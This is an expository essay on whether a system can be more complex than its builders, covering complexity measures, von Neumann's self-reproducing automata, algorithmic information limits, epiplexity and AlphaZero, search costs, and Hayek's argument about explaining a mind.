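# Can a system be built that is more complex than its builders, and what limits the complexity that design can reach?

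## What the question asks and how complexity is measured

People have long asked whether a maker can produce something more complex than itself. Theologians used the question to argue for God. The English clergyman William Paley wrote in 1802 that the eye gives the same proof of a maker as a telescope does. Charles Darwin answered that natural selection could produce the eye without anyone planning it. In the twentieth century, mathematicians addressed the question with theorems about machines that build machines, and engineers faced a practical version of it as their projects grew beyond what any one person could follow. The question now also bears on whether people can build an intelligence equal to or greater than their own.

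Familiar examples suggest different answers. A carpenter is more complex than a table, and most things people make are likewise simpler than their makers. But people also build computers, and nobody understands the whole of a modern computer. And evolution, a process without a mind, produced the carpenter.

### Three comparisons, and who counts as the builder

Some of the disagreement goes away once one separates three comparisons that people tend to run together.

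One can compare the product with the builder's body or brain. This comparison makes it look like a general rule that builders are more complex than what they build, as a carpenter is more complex than a table, because hardly any single artefact has nearly as many parts as a human brain.

One can instead compare the product with what the builder understands. A brain may be enormously complex and still hold little knowledge about the thing it is building. Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT, heard a speaker complain that fewer than 20 percent of Americans know how their telephone works, and wondered whether the speaker himself knew the rules for routing long-distance calls, the algorithms that suppress echo, or how the network was financed. *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026), a blog essay that retells the story, adds a newer version from job interviews for programmers,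 in which candidates are asked what happens when they type a web address and press enter. A full answer runs from the electrical signal of the key through the radio modulation of the wireless link down to the transistors, and no candidate can explain all of it. Made of Bugs, a blog on software, acknowledges that no single person understands every layer, but argues that essentially any particular question about a computer has a comprehensible answer for someone determined enough to dig. The two positions are compatible, since a person may be able to understand any part of a system on demand without ever holding all of it in mind. It matters a good deal which of these two kinds of understanding a builder needs.

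The remaining comparison is between the product and its written design. An acorn and a hundred-year-old oak carry the same DNA, as The Technium's *The Arc of Complexity* points out, yet most people would call the oak more complex. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the computing example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. The rules of the games and the learning procedure are simple to describe, but the trained model is large and plays better than any person. Whether the model is more complex than that short description depends on how complexity is measured.

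The answer also depends on who counts as the builder, which may be one person, an organisation, or an organisation together with its tools and inherited knowledge. A reader of the telephone essay described working in 1977 on an early all-digital telephone exchange. The team hoped to build it in clean layers but failed, because a century of analogue telephone practice would not fit into them. The company lent them a veteran engineer named George. Programmers went to his office all day to ask what some piece of old equipment would do next, and he thought about it or looked in his binders, and they wrote his answer into the code. No programmer on the team understood the exchange, but the team together with George and his binders came much closer to understanding it.

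Simon Wardley, whose remarks helped prompt the essay, made a similar point in reply. An executive who never reads code relies on a chain of people who do, so the understanding still exists somewhere, or someone can at least recover it. This seems right, but counting the whole organisation as the builder does not always solve the problem. The software engineer Sean Goedecke writes that people in large technology companies often have to read the code or run an experiment to find out how features interact, because the system changes while they try to document it. In such a company, the organisation's working knowledge does not cover everything the product does, even though every line had an author.

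Three comparisons and three possible builders make nine different claims, and someone who asserts one of them may well deny another.

### Measures of complexity

All nine claims need a measure of complexity. The physicist Seth Lloyd has counted 42 mathematical definitions of complexity, according to The Technium, and none can settle whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747. Five measures matter most for this question. Three objects help to tell them apart: a million decimal digits from rolling a fair ten-sided die, the first million digits of pi, and a mechanical watch.

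The simplest measure is the number of parts and connections. Each string of digits has a million parts, while a plain mechanical watch has a little over a hundred, so the watch comes last by far. Counting connections at least distinguishes a running watch from a heap of the same pieces. But the total depends on what counts as a part (the watch is also made of a vast number of atoms), and repeated parts are counted in full, so a long brick wall scores higher than the watch.

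Description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, removes the charge for repetition. Fix a universal computer *U*, meaning one that can run any program. The description length of a string *x* is then

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

the length in bits of the shortest program *p* that outputs exactly *x* and halts. A different programming language changes the result by at most a constant that does not depend on *x*, because one can always put a translator in front of the program.

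Each random decimal digit carries log₂10, or about 3.32, bits, so the million random digits need about 3.32 million bits. In principle a lucky string might have a shorter program, but there are too few short programs to go round: the chance that a random string is compressible by *c* bits or more is below 1 in 2ᶜ, which for a saving of just 20 bits is less than one in a million. The digits of pi look just as patternless, yet a program of a few hundred characters prints them all, so their description length is a few thousand bits at most. For the watch one must first choose a level of detail. Suppose that a set of drawings covers 130 parts with fifty numbers each for shape and material, at fifteen bits per number. That comes to 97,500 bits, roughly a thirtieth of the figure for the random digits. (These quantities are only illustrative. A description of the position of every atom would be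 vastly longer, and nearly all of it would record accidents in the grain of the metal.)

The noise therefore scores far higher on description length, and this is the measure's main fault. Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist at IBM, concludes in *Complexity in the Universe* that description length is better seen as a measure of randomness. In his account, the description length of a genome reflects how much of it the need to survive leaves undetermined, including many "frozen accidents", choices that evolution could just as well have made differently. The measure is also hard to apply, because no general procedure computes the description length of an arbitrary string. Usually one has only an upper limit, the length of the shortest program anyone has found.

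One solution is to describe only the regularities and leave out the accidents. Gell-Mann and Lloyd call the length of that compressed description effective complexity, and think it comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by "complexity". The random digits then score close to zero, as they should. But someone still has to decide which features are regularities, and can get it wrong. In Web of Stories' *Simplicity and complexity. Complex adaptive systems*, a 1997 interview, Murray Gell-Mann gave the example of the energy levels of atomic nuclei, which seem to need many separate rules. Physicists believe that they follow from two simple theories, by a calculation so long that nobody had yet carried it out.

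Bennett's own measure, logical depth, captures that kind of long calculation as the computing time a near-shortest program needs to produce the object. He first considered the running time of the shortest program, but as *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) explains, that time depends too much on the choice of computer, so he allowed slightly longer programs. In his version in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), an object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that computes it in time less than *d* is compressible by at least *s* bits. In other words, any explanation in which the object arose quickly contains at least *s* bits of ad hoc assumptions.

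The random digits are shallow, because the shortest program for them contains the digits and prints them, in around a million steps. A string of a million zeros is shallow too. A very short program for the first million digits of pi takes on the order of a trillion steps. A program that prints them from a stored list is much faster, but the definition excludes it because it is millions of bits longer than it needs to be. A program with cleverer multiplication is far faster than the shortest one and somewhat longer, so whether it counts depends on how much extra length the definition allows. Bennett says only that the digits of pi may be deep, since nobody has ruled out a short, fast program.

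The watch could be deep for a related reason. The shapes of its gear teeth follow largely from geometry and the need to keep time, so a program that started from those requirements and searched for a mechanism might be much shorter than the drawings but very slow to run. Nobody has written such a program, so the depth of the watch remains a matter of judgement. Bennett similarly calls fossils deep because they are plausible only as the product of a long evolution.

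Depth has its own weaknesses. One can sometimes prove, with enormous effort, that an object is deep, but never that it is shallow. Depth can also depend heavily on the slack. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, construct a series of strings whose depth grows faster than any computable function at one setting of the slack, but only at a computable rate when the slack is one bit larger. Finally, depth does not measure whether an object does anything. Bennett wanted this, since a dead body and a book seem complex to him although they do not function, but whether an object works is the main thing for someone asking what builders can achieve.

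Functional information puts the function back. The biologist Jack Szostak proposed it in 2003, and *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) develops it. Choose a function and a required level of performance *E*, and let *F(E)* be the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform at least that well. Then

I(E) = −log₂ F(E).

The chapter's example is a ten-letter message that brings the fire brigade to the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. Of the 26¹⁰ possible ten-letter strings, perhaps a thousand would work, including misspelt ones, which gives about 37 bits (the chapter has 36). The value ranges from zero, if every arrangement works, to the number of bits needed to single out one arrangement, if only one works.

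The functional information in the digit strings depends on the function chosen. The die rolls contain almost none as a table of random numbers for drawing a statistical sample, because nearly any other rolls would have done. If the same digits are the key to a coded message whose recipient holds the only other copy, they contain the full 3.32 million bits. Someone who wants the circumference of a circle to about fifteen decimal places needs only the first sixteen of the million digits of pi, or 53 bits. The watch has an obvious function, but nobody can count all the arrangements that would tell the time. An upper limit can still be calculated. If each of the 6,500 numbers in the imaginary drawings can vary independently over eight neighbouring values without harm, three bits per number are unnecessary, and the functional information is at most 78,000 bits. The true figure is lower, since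 different mechanisms also keep time.

The dependence on context is a limitation. Robert Hazen, a mineralogist who has extended the idea beyond biology, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) that functional information is impossible to calculate for most physical objects, even in principle, and that nobody can calculate it for even a single living cell. He thinks an approximate sense of it is enough. That is often true when comparing two designs for the same job, but probably not when comparing a carpenter with a table, because the two have no function in common.

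These measures can therefore rank the same systems in opposite orders, so a claim that a product is more complex than its builder means little without a stated measure.

### Design and selection

Builders can also differ in whether they arrive at a product by design or by selection. In design, the maker represents the product and predicts how it will work before building it. In selection, something produces variants and the ones that do better on a test survive, whether or not anyone knows why they do better. Darwin illustrated the contrast when he wrote that people can no longer argue that the hinge of a bivalve shell must have had an intelligent maker, as the hinge of a door does.

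The door hinge may be a less pure case than he implied. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, draws on Darwin's studies of animal breeders. Some bred towards a goal, but Darwin thought that what he called unconscious selection mattered more. In unconscious selection, people kept and bred from their best animals with no plan to change the breed. The first person to prefer a pigeon with a slightly larger tail did not foresee the fantail. Wasserman thinks much of human craft works the same way. Researchers measured the sound-holes of 470 violins and traced the shape further back. They found that it had changed gradually, from round openings in tenth-century fiddles to the long f-holes of the classical Cremona workshops, and that the later shapes gave more acoustic power. The researchers attribute this change to small copying errors and a preference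 for louder instruments. The measurements fit that account, but they would also fit a series of makers who each tried a small change on purpose.

Most construction mixes design and selection. Castle, Stock and Gorochowski (2024), in *Engineering is evolution*, place every method on one spectrum, according to how many variants it tests at once and over how many rounds. Their example is a promoter, a short stretch of DNA that switches on a gene, for which there are around 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. Someone with no prior knowledge would have to search through all of them to find the best, while someone with complete knowledge would write it down at the first attempt. Real engineers use what they know to discard almost all the possibilities, then build some of the rest and keep the best. They need to know less if a weak promoter will do, since about one in ten random sequences of a hundred DNA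 letters shows some promoter activity. Castle and colleagues conclude that design and evolution follow the same process. This is a useful way to see the continuity, but it plays down the fact, important here, that a designer needs a model of how the thing works to reject most candidates by prediction, whereas a selection test requires no model.

### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical proof provides the most secure evidence on the question but has the narrowest scope. A theorem can show that a certain kind of machine does or does not exist, but only for quantities with an exact definition. Whether a maker must understand a thing in order to make it depends partly on what understanding is, so philosophical argument helps there, mostly by exposing bad inferences. The theory of natural selection lets us calculate how fast a process without foresight accumulates information, and whether there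 is a limit to how much it can accumulate.

Experiments can separate causes that are hard to tell apart in the historical record. Researchers can test whether volunteers improve a device they cannot explain, or choose what an artificial evolution selects for and examine the results. These experiments usually involve systems much smaller than the ones people care about. For large systems, the records of projects such as Apollo show what organisations have achieved, although nobody can rerun Apollo with a different organisation. Genomes and brains allow a direct comparison between a written design and its product.

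Trained neural networks are the most awkward case and perhaps the most informative. People design the learning procedure, and an automatic process then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the network does better on a test. Researchers can read all of these numbers, so they can check how far the builders' understanding falls short of what they have built.

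## Formal results on machines and programs that produce others

The mathematician von Neumann (1966) pointed out in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* that two opposite answers to the question can each seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. More generally, an automaton that builds another seems to need a complete description of it and rules for building it, so complexity should fall from maker to product. But organisms descend from much simpler organisms, and it is hard to see how the ancestor could have contained any description of its distant descendants.

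Von Neumann put the problem this way in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He died before he could prepare them for print, and Arthur Burks edited them from a faulty transcript, so some of the wording is Burks's. Von Neumann had no definition of complexity. He meant roughly how difficult and involved a machine's tasks can be, which is closer to functional information than to description length, but he thought his conclusion would hold even if complexity were just the number of parts.

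### Von Neumann's constructor

Nobody in 1949 understood organisms well enough to settle the matter by studying them, so von Neumann used imaginary machines that he could specify completely. The machines float in a container with an unlimited supply of simple parts, of a dozen or so kinds. Burks reconstructed eight of these kinds from notes on von Neumann's 1948 lectures: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a part that welds and a part that cuts. A machine catches a part that drifts into it, tests what kind it is (a girder, for instance, does not carry a signal) and welds it into place. Von Neumann ignored fuel and forces. He warned that the choice of parts can decide the result, because no problem is left to solve if the list includes parts as capable as whole organisms.

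The machine has three components and a tape. The tape is a chain of girders that records a binary description of some machine X, with a side piece for each one and none for each zero. Von Neumann called this description φ(X).

- The constructor, A, reads φ(X) and builds X from loose parts, using up the tape as it goes.
- The copier, B, turns any tape into two identical tapes.
- The controller, C, runs B, then lets A consume one of the two tapes, and finally attaches the other to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

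So A + B + C with the tape φ(X) produces X with the tape φ(X). Now let X be A + B + C itself:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

The machine has reproduced. (In this version the parent ends up without a tape. Burks noted that a copier that made three tapes instead of two would leave one for each machine.)

The tape only has to describe A, B and C, because the machine uses it in two ways. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it mark by mark, without interpreting it, to give the offspring its own tape. The tape therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on for ever.

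None of this yet shows an increase in complexity, as von Neumann said explicitly. On any reasonable view φ(X) is as complex as X, so a constructor and its tape together have made nothing more complex than themselves. But the constructor alone is a fixed machine, and with a long enough tape it can build things of any size. Whether the product is more complex than the builder therefore depends on whether the instructions count as part of the builder, much as it did for the telephone programmers and George's binders.

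Von Neumann then added an arbitrary further device, D, to the description:

Von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata describes how a machine can build another machine that contains all of its own parts and more. The parent has a constructor A that builds machines from descriptions, a copier B that copies descriptions, and a controller C that coordinates the two. If φ(X) is the description of X, and the parent is given a description of itself combined with another machine D, it builds the combined machine and gives it a copy of the description: (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D).

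The offspring has all the parts of its parent plus D, and its own offspring will have D too. Suppose a random accident alters one element. If the element is in A, B or C, the machine will usually fail to reproduce properly. If it is in the tape's description of A, B or C, the offspring will be sterile. But if it is in the description of D, the offspring will have a modified device D′ and a tape that describes D′, so the change passes to all later generations.

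In *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000), the artificial life researcher Barry McMullin argued that von Neumann's construction was meant to explain how complexity can grow, and that self-copying was only a means. He thought readers were mistaken to remember it as a solution to the problem of self-copying. Copying alone is easy, since even a growing crystal does it, and von Neumann mentioned crystals as something that nobody would want to call self-reproducing. The construction gives more than copying because it defines a family of machines that share A, B and C and differ in D. Accidental changes to the tape can turn one member into another, so a lineage can in principle pass from simple machines to complex ones even though no early member contained the description of a late one.

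The text supports this reading, since the lecture sets out the paradox about growth before it turns to self-reproduction, and von Neumann listed evolution as a separate question in a later manuscript. He promised positive answers about construction and self-reproduction but left the question about evolution largely open, because it first needed a clearer meaning for "efficiency". His construction does not guarantee that any sequence of accidental changes to D will yield a machine that does more than its ancestors.

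### The threshold

Von Neumann inferred from the construction that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only make machines simpler than itself. Once a machine has enough parts, it can make others that are as complex or more so, and complexity can keep growing without limit. He thought the minimum would be in the millions for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, though he admitted he had no good estimate.

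The construction supports only half of this claim. If someone can work out A, B and C in detail, then machines above the threshold exist. But this does not show that every smaller machine must degenerate, and von Neumann acknowledged that he could not prove his designs were the smallest possible. The idea is still plausible for one particular ability, the ability to follow any description. A machine without it can build only what its own structure dictates, however long its tape is.

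The construction also assumes that parts never fail. Von Neumann discussed failure separately and thought that it limited the complexity of real machines. He estimated that a computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each switching 100,000 times a second, would run for seven hours without an error only if each tube failed no more than once in 10¹³ operations, and he doubted that any tube was that reliable. If any single error were fatal, a nervous system of 10¹⁰ neurons would need a failure rate of about 1 in 10²⁰ to last sixty years. Neurons are probably much less reliable than this, so the brain must keep working despite errors, whereas the computers of the time stopped at the first one. He suspected that artificial machines might already be close to the greatest complexity they could reach without a much better theory, but added that such statements can sound ridiculous five years later. Machines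 have since become far more complex, and processors now contain billions of transistors, which fail far less often than tubes.

### How much a deterministic process can add

Algorithmic information theory, which grew up in the 1960s, makes part of von Neumann's problem exact. Let *x* be any object that one can write as a string of bits, and let *f* be any procedure that turns it into another. Finzi and colleagues give the basic limit as

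K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

The description length of the output *f(x)* is at most that of the input *x* plus that of the procedure *f*, plus a constant *c*. This is because a program can print *f(x)* by running the shortest program for *f* on the result of the shortest program for *x*, so the shortest program for *f(x)* cannot be longer than this combined program. The constant *c* covers the length of the instruction that joins the two programs and does not depend on *x*.

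A closed process that runs for a long time can add a little more. Let *s₀* be its starting state, *F* the rule for one step, and *sₜ* its state after *t* steps. Anyone who knows *s₀*, *F* and *t* can run the process and print *sₜ*, so

K(sₜ) ≤ K(s₀) + K(F) + K(t) + c.

Writing the number *t* in binary takes about log₂ *t* bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. A computer that performs a billion steps a second for a year takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps, and log₂ of that is about 55. A year of running can add about 55 bits to the description length, plus a dozen or so for the end marker, and running for a thousand years would add only ten more. A simple counter that starts at zero and adds one at each step comes close to this limit, because after *t* steps it displays *t*, and most values of *t* have no description much shorter than their own digits.

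The process in effect gains only information about when somebody looked at it. If it stops by a rule of its own, the term in *t* disappears, because a program can run the process until it stops.

Random input raises the limit. If the procedure also receives a string *r* of coin tosses, K(r) is added to the right-hand side of the inequality, and a thousand tosses can add about a thousand bits. Von Neumann's accidents also add bits, but fewer. If one element of a million-element binary tape flips, describing the new tape requires adding the position of the flip, which takes up to 20 bits. Observations of the environment count as input too. An engineer who designs a bridge after decades of schooling and practice is not a closed system in any useful sense, so the limit on closed processes has little relevance to the engineer. The number of added bits does not show whether any of them are useful,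 or how fast natural selection can collect the useful ones.

### A short program that prints every design

A program can also be far simpler than most of what it prints. For example, a program that prints every binary number from a thousand zeros to a thousand ones needs only a line or two of code, or a few hundred bits. The list has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, about 10³⁰¹, but its description length is no more than those few hundred bits. By the counting argument that applies to random digits, fewer than one in a thousand entries has a description of 990 bits or less. A typical entry is therefore several times as complex as the whole list.

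This is compatible with the limit on deterministic processes, because singling out one entry requires giving its position in the list, and for most entries that position is itself a number of about a thousand bits. The same thousand bits appear in the formula for a process of *t* steps, because the program takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to reach a typical entry.

The list contains every design, good or bad, that can be written in a thousand bits. In one sense, the program's author has produced them all. But nobody has picked one out, which a builder must do to deliver a single working design.

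### What a maker can prove about its product

A person can produce a string with a greater description length than a given machine or theory by tossing a coin enough times, but Gregory Chaitin's 1974 incompleteness theorem limits proofs that a particular string has a large description length. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with rules of inference. For every such system that proves no falsehoods, there is a number *L* such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its description length exceeds *L*, although nearly all long strings do exceed it.

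The proof turns a supposed success into a contradiction. Write a program that goes through all the proofs in the system, one after another, until it finds a proof that some particular string *x* has a description length above *L*. The program then prints *x* and stops. It has to contain the axioms and rules, which take K(S) bits for a system *S*, the number *L*, which takes about log₂ *L* bits, and a fixed search routine of *c* bits. If *L* is larger than

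K(S) + log₂ L + c,

then the program is shorter than *L* bits. But it prints *x*, and *x* is supposed to have no program that short. So the search never finds anything, and the system contains no such proof for any string at all.

The number *L* is therefore only slightly larger than the system's description length. Drawing on Chaitin's later work, Finzi and colleagues put *L* at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. They contrast this with the terabytes of information in the largest AI models.

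A sequence of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits, but no ordinary system of axioms can prove this for the particular sequence tossed. Adding an axiom that asserts it would make the system about a million bits longer, because the axiom would have to contain the sequence. An upper limit on the length of an object's shortest description is easier to prove, because the length of any program that prints the object is such a limit.

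So a maker may well build something more complex than itself by this measure and be unable to prove it. The theorem also applies less clearly to people than to formal systems, because nobody knows whether a single set of axioms captures everything that human mathematicians could prove.

### Observers with limited computing power

Information theory has a related limit, the data-processing inequality. Let *W* be something in the world, *X* some data that depend on it, and *Y* anything that one makes from *X*. Write I(X;W) for the mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *W*. Then

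I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W).

Sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate may make the plate easier to read, but it cannot add information about what was on it. Using coin tosses in the process can increase the output's description length without limit, but it still adds no information about the plate, because the tosses are unrelated to it.

After thousands of hours on specialised chips, AlphaZero's network held megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the relative value of the pieces. Yet these limits seem to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing beyond its short rules and learning procedure. The random numbers that such programs use do little to change this implication, since they normally come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random.

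Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to the assumption, made in both theories, that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could easily rerun the training, so if they already had the rules, they would learn nothing new from the trained network. Real observers cannot do this, so having the rules is very different for them from having the result of years of computation.

Their alternative measure, epiplexity, depends on a limit *T* on computing time. Consider all programs *P* that run within the limit and assign a probability to each possible value of the data *X*. Choose the program *P\** that makes

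|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

as small as possible. Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E[log₂ 1/P(X)] is the average number of further bits that one needs to record the data once one has the program. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the chosen program, |P\*|. The remaining bits, E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)], are the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to an observer with that much time.

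Random digits have almost no epiplexity, because the best program just gives every string the same probability. A string that alternates between zero and one has little of either quantity. Data have high epiplexity when a long program makes them so much more predictable that it saves more bits in describing them than its extra length adds.

Finzi and colleagues prove that computation can create apparent randomness, assuming, as most cryptographers do, that good pseudorandom generators exist. When such a generator stretches *k* random bits into *n* bits, the time-bounded entropy rises by nearly *n* − *k*, although the description length hardly changes. If it stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, almost the whole output looks like new randomness to any observer who cannot break the generator. This output is noise, so its epiplexity, or learnable structure, stays close to zero. They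 prove a much weaker result about structure, which is that the epiplexity of some data grows at least with the logarithm of the data's size. They call this growth very modest. The case that computation creates a lot of learnable structure therefore rests mainly on experiments.

One of these used elementary cellular automata. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each zero or one, in which a cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues ran each of three rules for 48 steps from random rows of 64 cells. They then trained neural networks of the kind used for language models to predict the final row from the first, on data sets of 100 million tokens (the units in which such networks process data).

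| Rule | What training did | Apparent randomness | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The network soon predicted almost perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The network made no progress | High | Close to none |
| 54 | The network kept improving slowly with more computation | Medium | High |

Each of the three rules takes eight bits to write down, and the researchers ran them for the same number of steps, but only one produced much that a network could learn. The outcome therefore depends on more than the amount of computation. Finzi and colleagues partly explain why. If a short, fast program can undo a transformation, as one can for Rule 15, the transformation cannot add much information, even for a limited observer.

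One way to estimate epiplexity is to add up how far the prediction error is above its final level throughout training. A stricter method usually gives a figure several times smaller, but the two mostly agree on which data have more epiplexity.

A further experiment with rule 54 shows that the amount of structure in the data also depends on the computation available to the network learning it. Some networks could work out the intermediate rows one at a time instead of predicting the last row directly. With little computation, they did worse than the others. Above a certain amount, they suddenly did better, probably because they had learned the simple rule and were applying it, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Below that amount, the networks had learned a larger set of patterns as a substitute for a calculation that needed more computation than they had. The same holds in principle for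 chess, where a short program that searched every line of play to the end would need none of AlphaZero's knowledge, but would take far too long to run.

AlphaZero is barely more complex than the short program that made it when measured by description length, but much more complex for any observer with realistic computing power. The second comparison seems to me more relevant to builders, since they all have limited computing power.

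Structure from pure computation may be of no use for anything else. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, using two networks that both started from random settings. One wrote short programs in a minimal programming language. The other learned to predict what the programs printed, without any text, images or other natural data. The researchers rewarded the program-writing network for output that pushed the predicting network further in the direction in which it had recently been learning. They had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that just by adding random bytes.

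With more computation, the predicting network steadily improved at predicting natural data it had never trained on, including text, images, speech and melodies. It improved much more slowly when trained on programs drawn from a fixed distribution, so the choice of programs mattered as well as the amount of computation. The training was not entirely separate from natural data, because the researchers used performance on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, and they picked the reward after trying several.

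These results do not violate the data-processing inequality. Apart from that small leak, the network cannot have learned any particular fact about the world, such as the name of a city. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that it learned general regularities, such as copying, recursion and nesting, which help with many kinds of data. A builder can apparently get many such regularities from computation alone, but it has to get facts about the world from outside.

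### Useful complexity and the cost of search

Builders mostly want things that work, and no theorem of this kind sets a similar limit on functional information. If someone needs all of the first million digits of pi, only one string of a million digits will do, so its functional information is 3.32 million bits. A program of a few thousand bits can print that string, so a maker can produce something whose functional information is a thousand times the maker's own description length.

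Whenever a short program can test whether a candidate works, a search can find a working one by trying all the candidates in turn and stopping at the first that passes. The result has a description length no greater than that of the test and the search routine together, however rare working candidates are, but the search takes longer as they become rarer. If the functional information is *I* bits, one candidate in 2ᴵ works, and a blind search has to try about that many. At a billion candidates a second, 40 bits take 18 minutes, 60 bits take 37 years, and 100 bits take 40 trillion years.

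Knowledge can replace search. Mathematicians, for example, know how to calculate the digits of pi, so they don't have to search for them blindly. In *The program is still there*, a single-author preprint, Silva (2026) tries to measure how much searching knowledge can replace when the problem is to find a short program that generates a given sequence. Such programs can be hard to spot. The central column of rule 30 looks chaotic, but a program of 74.5 bits generates its first 500 terms. Silva considers searches that get information about a candidate program only from its score, meaning how much of the sequence it reproduces. Under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge about the problem's structure that someone builds into such a search removes at most one bit of searching, which means it at most halves the number of candidates left to try.

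The difficulty depends heavily on how many choices must be right together before the score improves. In one family of problems the searcher has to find *k* hidden binary choices, and the score moves only when a whole block of *κ* of them is right. The best possible search then needs on average

1 + (k/κ)(2^κ − 1)/2

tries. For 40 hidden choices, that is 21 tries if the score responds to each choice separately, about 640 if it responds to blocks of eight, and about 550 billion if all 40 must be right at once. In a closely related family of that last kind, someone who understands how the program works can skip the search. The first term of the sequence already encodes the hidden choices, and a few arithmetic operations per choice are enough to read them off.

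## Whether a maker must understand what it makes

Understanding can save a builder an impossibly long search, but that doesn't mean every builder must understand what it builds. The strongest case for a limit set by understanding comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that no mind can fully explain a mind.

### Hayek's limit

Hayek's argument starts from his view of the brain as an apparatus that classifies. He held that we perceive something by responding to it as a member of a class, and that we explain something by classifying many elements jointly, in a model that reproduces how they act together.

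1. A fully detailed explanation requires a model in the brain that can represent what each element would do, both in the actual situation and in the many others that might have arisen.
2. To form such models, the brain must respond differently to every combination of elements that differs in a relevant way.
3. The complexity of an object is the number of headings, *n*, under which the apparatus classifies it.
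4. The complexity of the apparatus is the number of kinds of object to which it can respond differently.
5. If each heading is a yes-or-no matter, there are 2ⁿ kinds, and 2ⁿ is always larger than *n*.
6. So an apparatus is always more complex than anything it can classify, and no brain can explain in full detail anything as complex as itself.

Hayek's simplest illustration is a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine needs a different response for each of many lengths. If objects are sorted under twenty yes-or-no headings instead, there are 1,048,576 possible kinds. Hayek inferred that a more complex brain might explain ours but could not explain itself.

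The weak point is the comparison between *n* and 2ⁿ, because the two numbers count different things. A sorting machine with twenty yes-or-no sensors can tell over a million kinds of object apart, so its complexity as an apparatus is over a million. But an engineer may need only a few dozen headings to describe the machine itself, sensor by sensor. A brain that explains a brain is both apparatus and object in the argument, and the conclusion follows only if the brain's complexity is the same number in both roles.

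Hayek answered that a scheme of classification has as many features to describe as there are kinds, because two schemes can differ in their response to any one of the 2ⁿ kinds. This is true of a scheme with no pattern, which one could only write out as a table with a million entries. But the sensors in the twenty-sensor machine work independently, so a short description covers its whole table. Whether a brain is more like the patternless table or the machine is an empirical question, which we cannot settle by counting kinds.

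A weaker limit does hold. A brain would need all its capacity to record an arbitrary state of an equally large brain, leaving none to work out what that brain will do next. But people can also store information on paper and computers, and a state with a pattern takes less space to record than an arbitrary one.

Hayek added that a complete account of the world as we perceive it would have to include a picture of the mind's picture, a picture of that picture, and so on without end. Von Neumann's machine avoids a similar regress by copying its tape without interpreting it. Such copying is enough for a builder, though it doesn't help someone who wants an explanation.

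The limit applies only to explanations of the detail, which Hayek distinguished from explanations of the principle. Most people can learn how clockwork moves a pair of hands at constant speeds, which is an explanation of the principle. But even a clockmaker cannot predict exactly how fast a particular clock will run before building it. Similarly, a physicist may know how waves form on water and still be unable to predict the shape of a particular wave on the ocean. Hayek thought the difference was one of degree. For most things, people can add detail to a model until it is as accurate as they need, but he thought that for the mind they would always have to stop at the principle.

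This limits makers only if a maker must be able to explain the product in detail, and Hayek rejected that premise. He thought it logically possible for people who knew only the principle by which the brain works to build a machine that fully reproduced the brain's action and predicted what the brain would do. He compared this to building a calculating machine to solve a new problem, when the builders know beforehand only that the answer will conform to the principles they built in.

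The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used Hayek's book in roughly this spirit. In his 1958 paper on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, he valued it as a suggestion of what to look for rather than as a finished theory, as Marsh (2010) recounts in *Hayek*. Hayek's limit could still slow anyone who insists on understanding the mind before building one, a worry close to the "complexity brake" that Paul Allen and Mark Greaves later described.

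### A designer at least as complex as the design

A much older principle holds that a designer must be at least as complex as what it designs. Descartes used a related principle in 1641, when he argued that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. Arguments for God from the design of living things often rely on a similar assumption, that such intricate things must come from a still greater mind.

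In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) and *The God Delusion* (2006), Richard Dawkins used the principle to argue against a creator. He argued that any god able to design living things must be at least as complex as they are, so invoking one does not explain organised complexity. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga replied that Dawkins defines complexity by the arrangement of parts, and that God, being immaterial, has no parts. The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that unlimited knowledge is a simpler hypothesis than any limited amount of it.

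Description length gives some support to both sides. If a maker's mind contains a complete plan of the product, describing the mind and the plan's location in it is enough to specify the plan, so the mind and the location together need at least about as many bits as the plan. If the mind contains only a few plans, the location takes very few bits, and the mind must be at least about as complex as the plan. But a mind that contained every possible plan might have a very short description, like the program that prints every thousand-bit design. Nearly all the information would then be in the choice of which plan to carry out. The theological dispute therefore depends partly on whether that choice counts as part of the creator.

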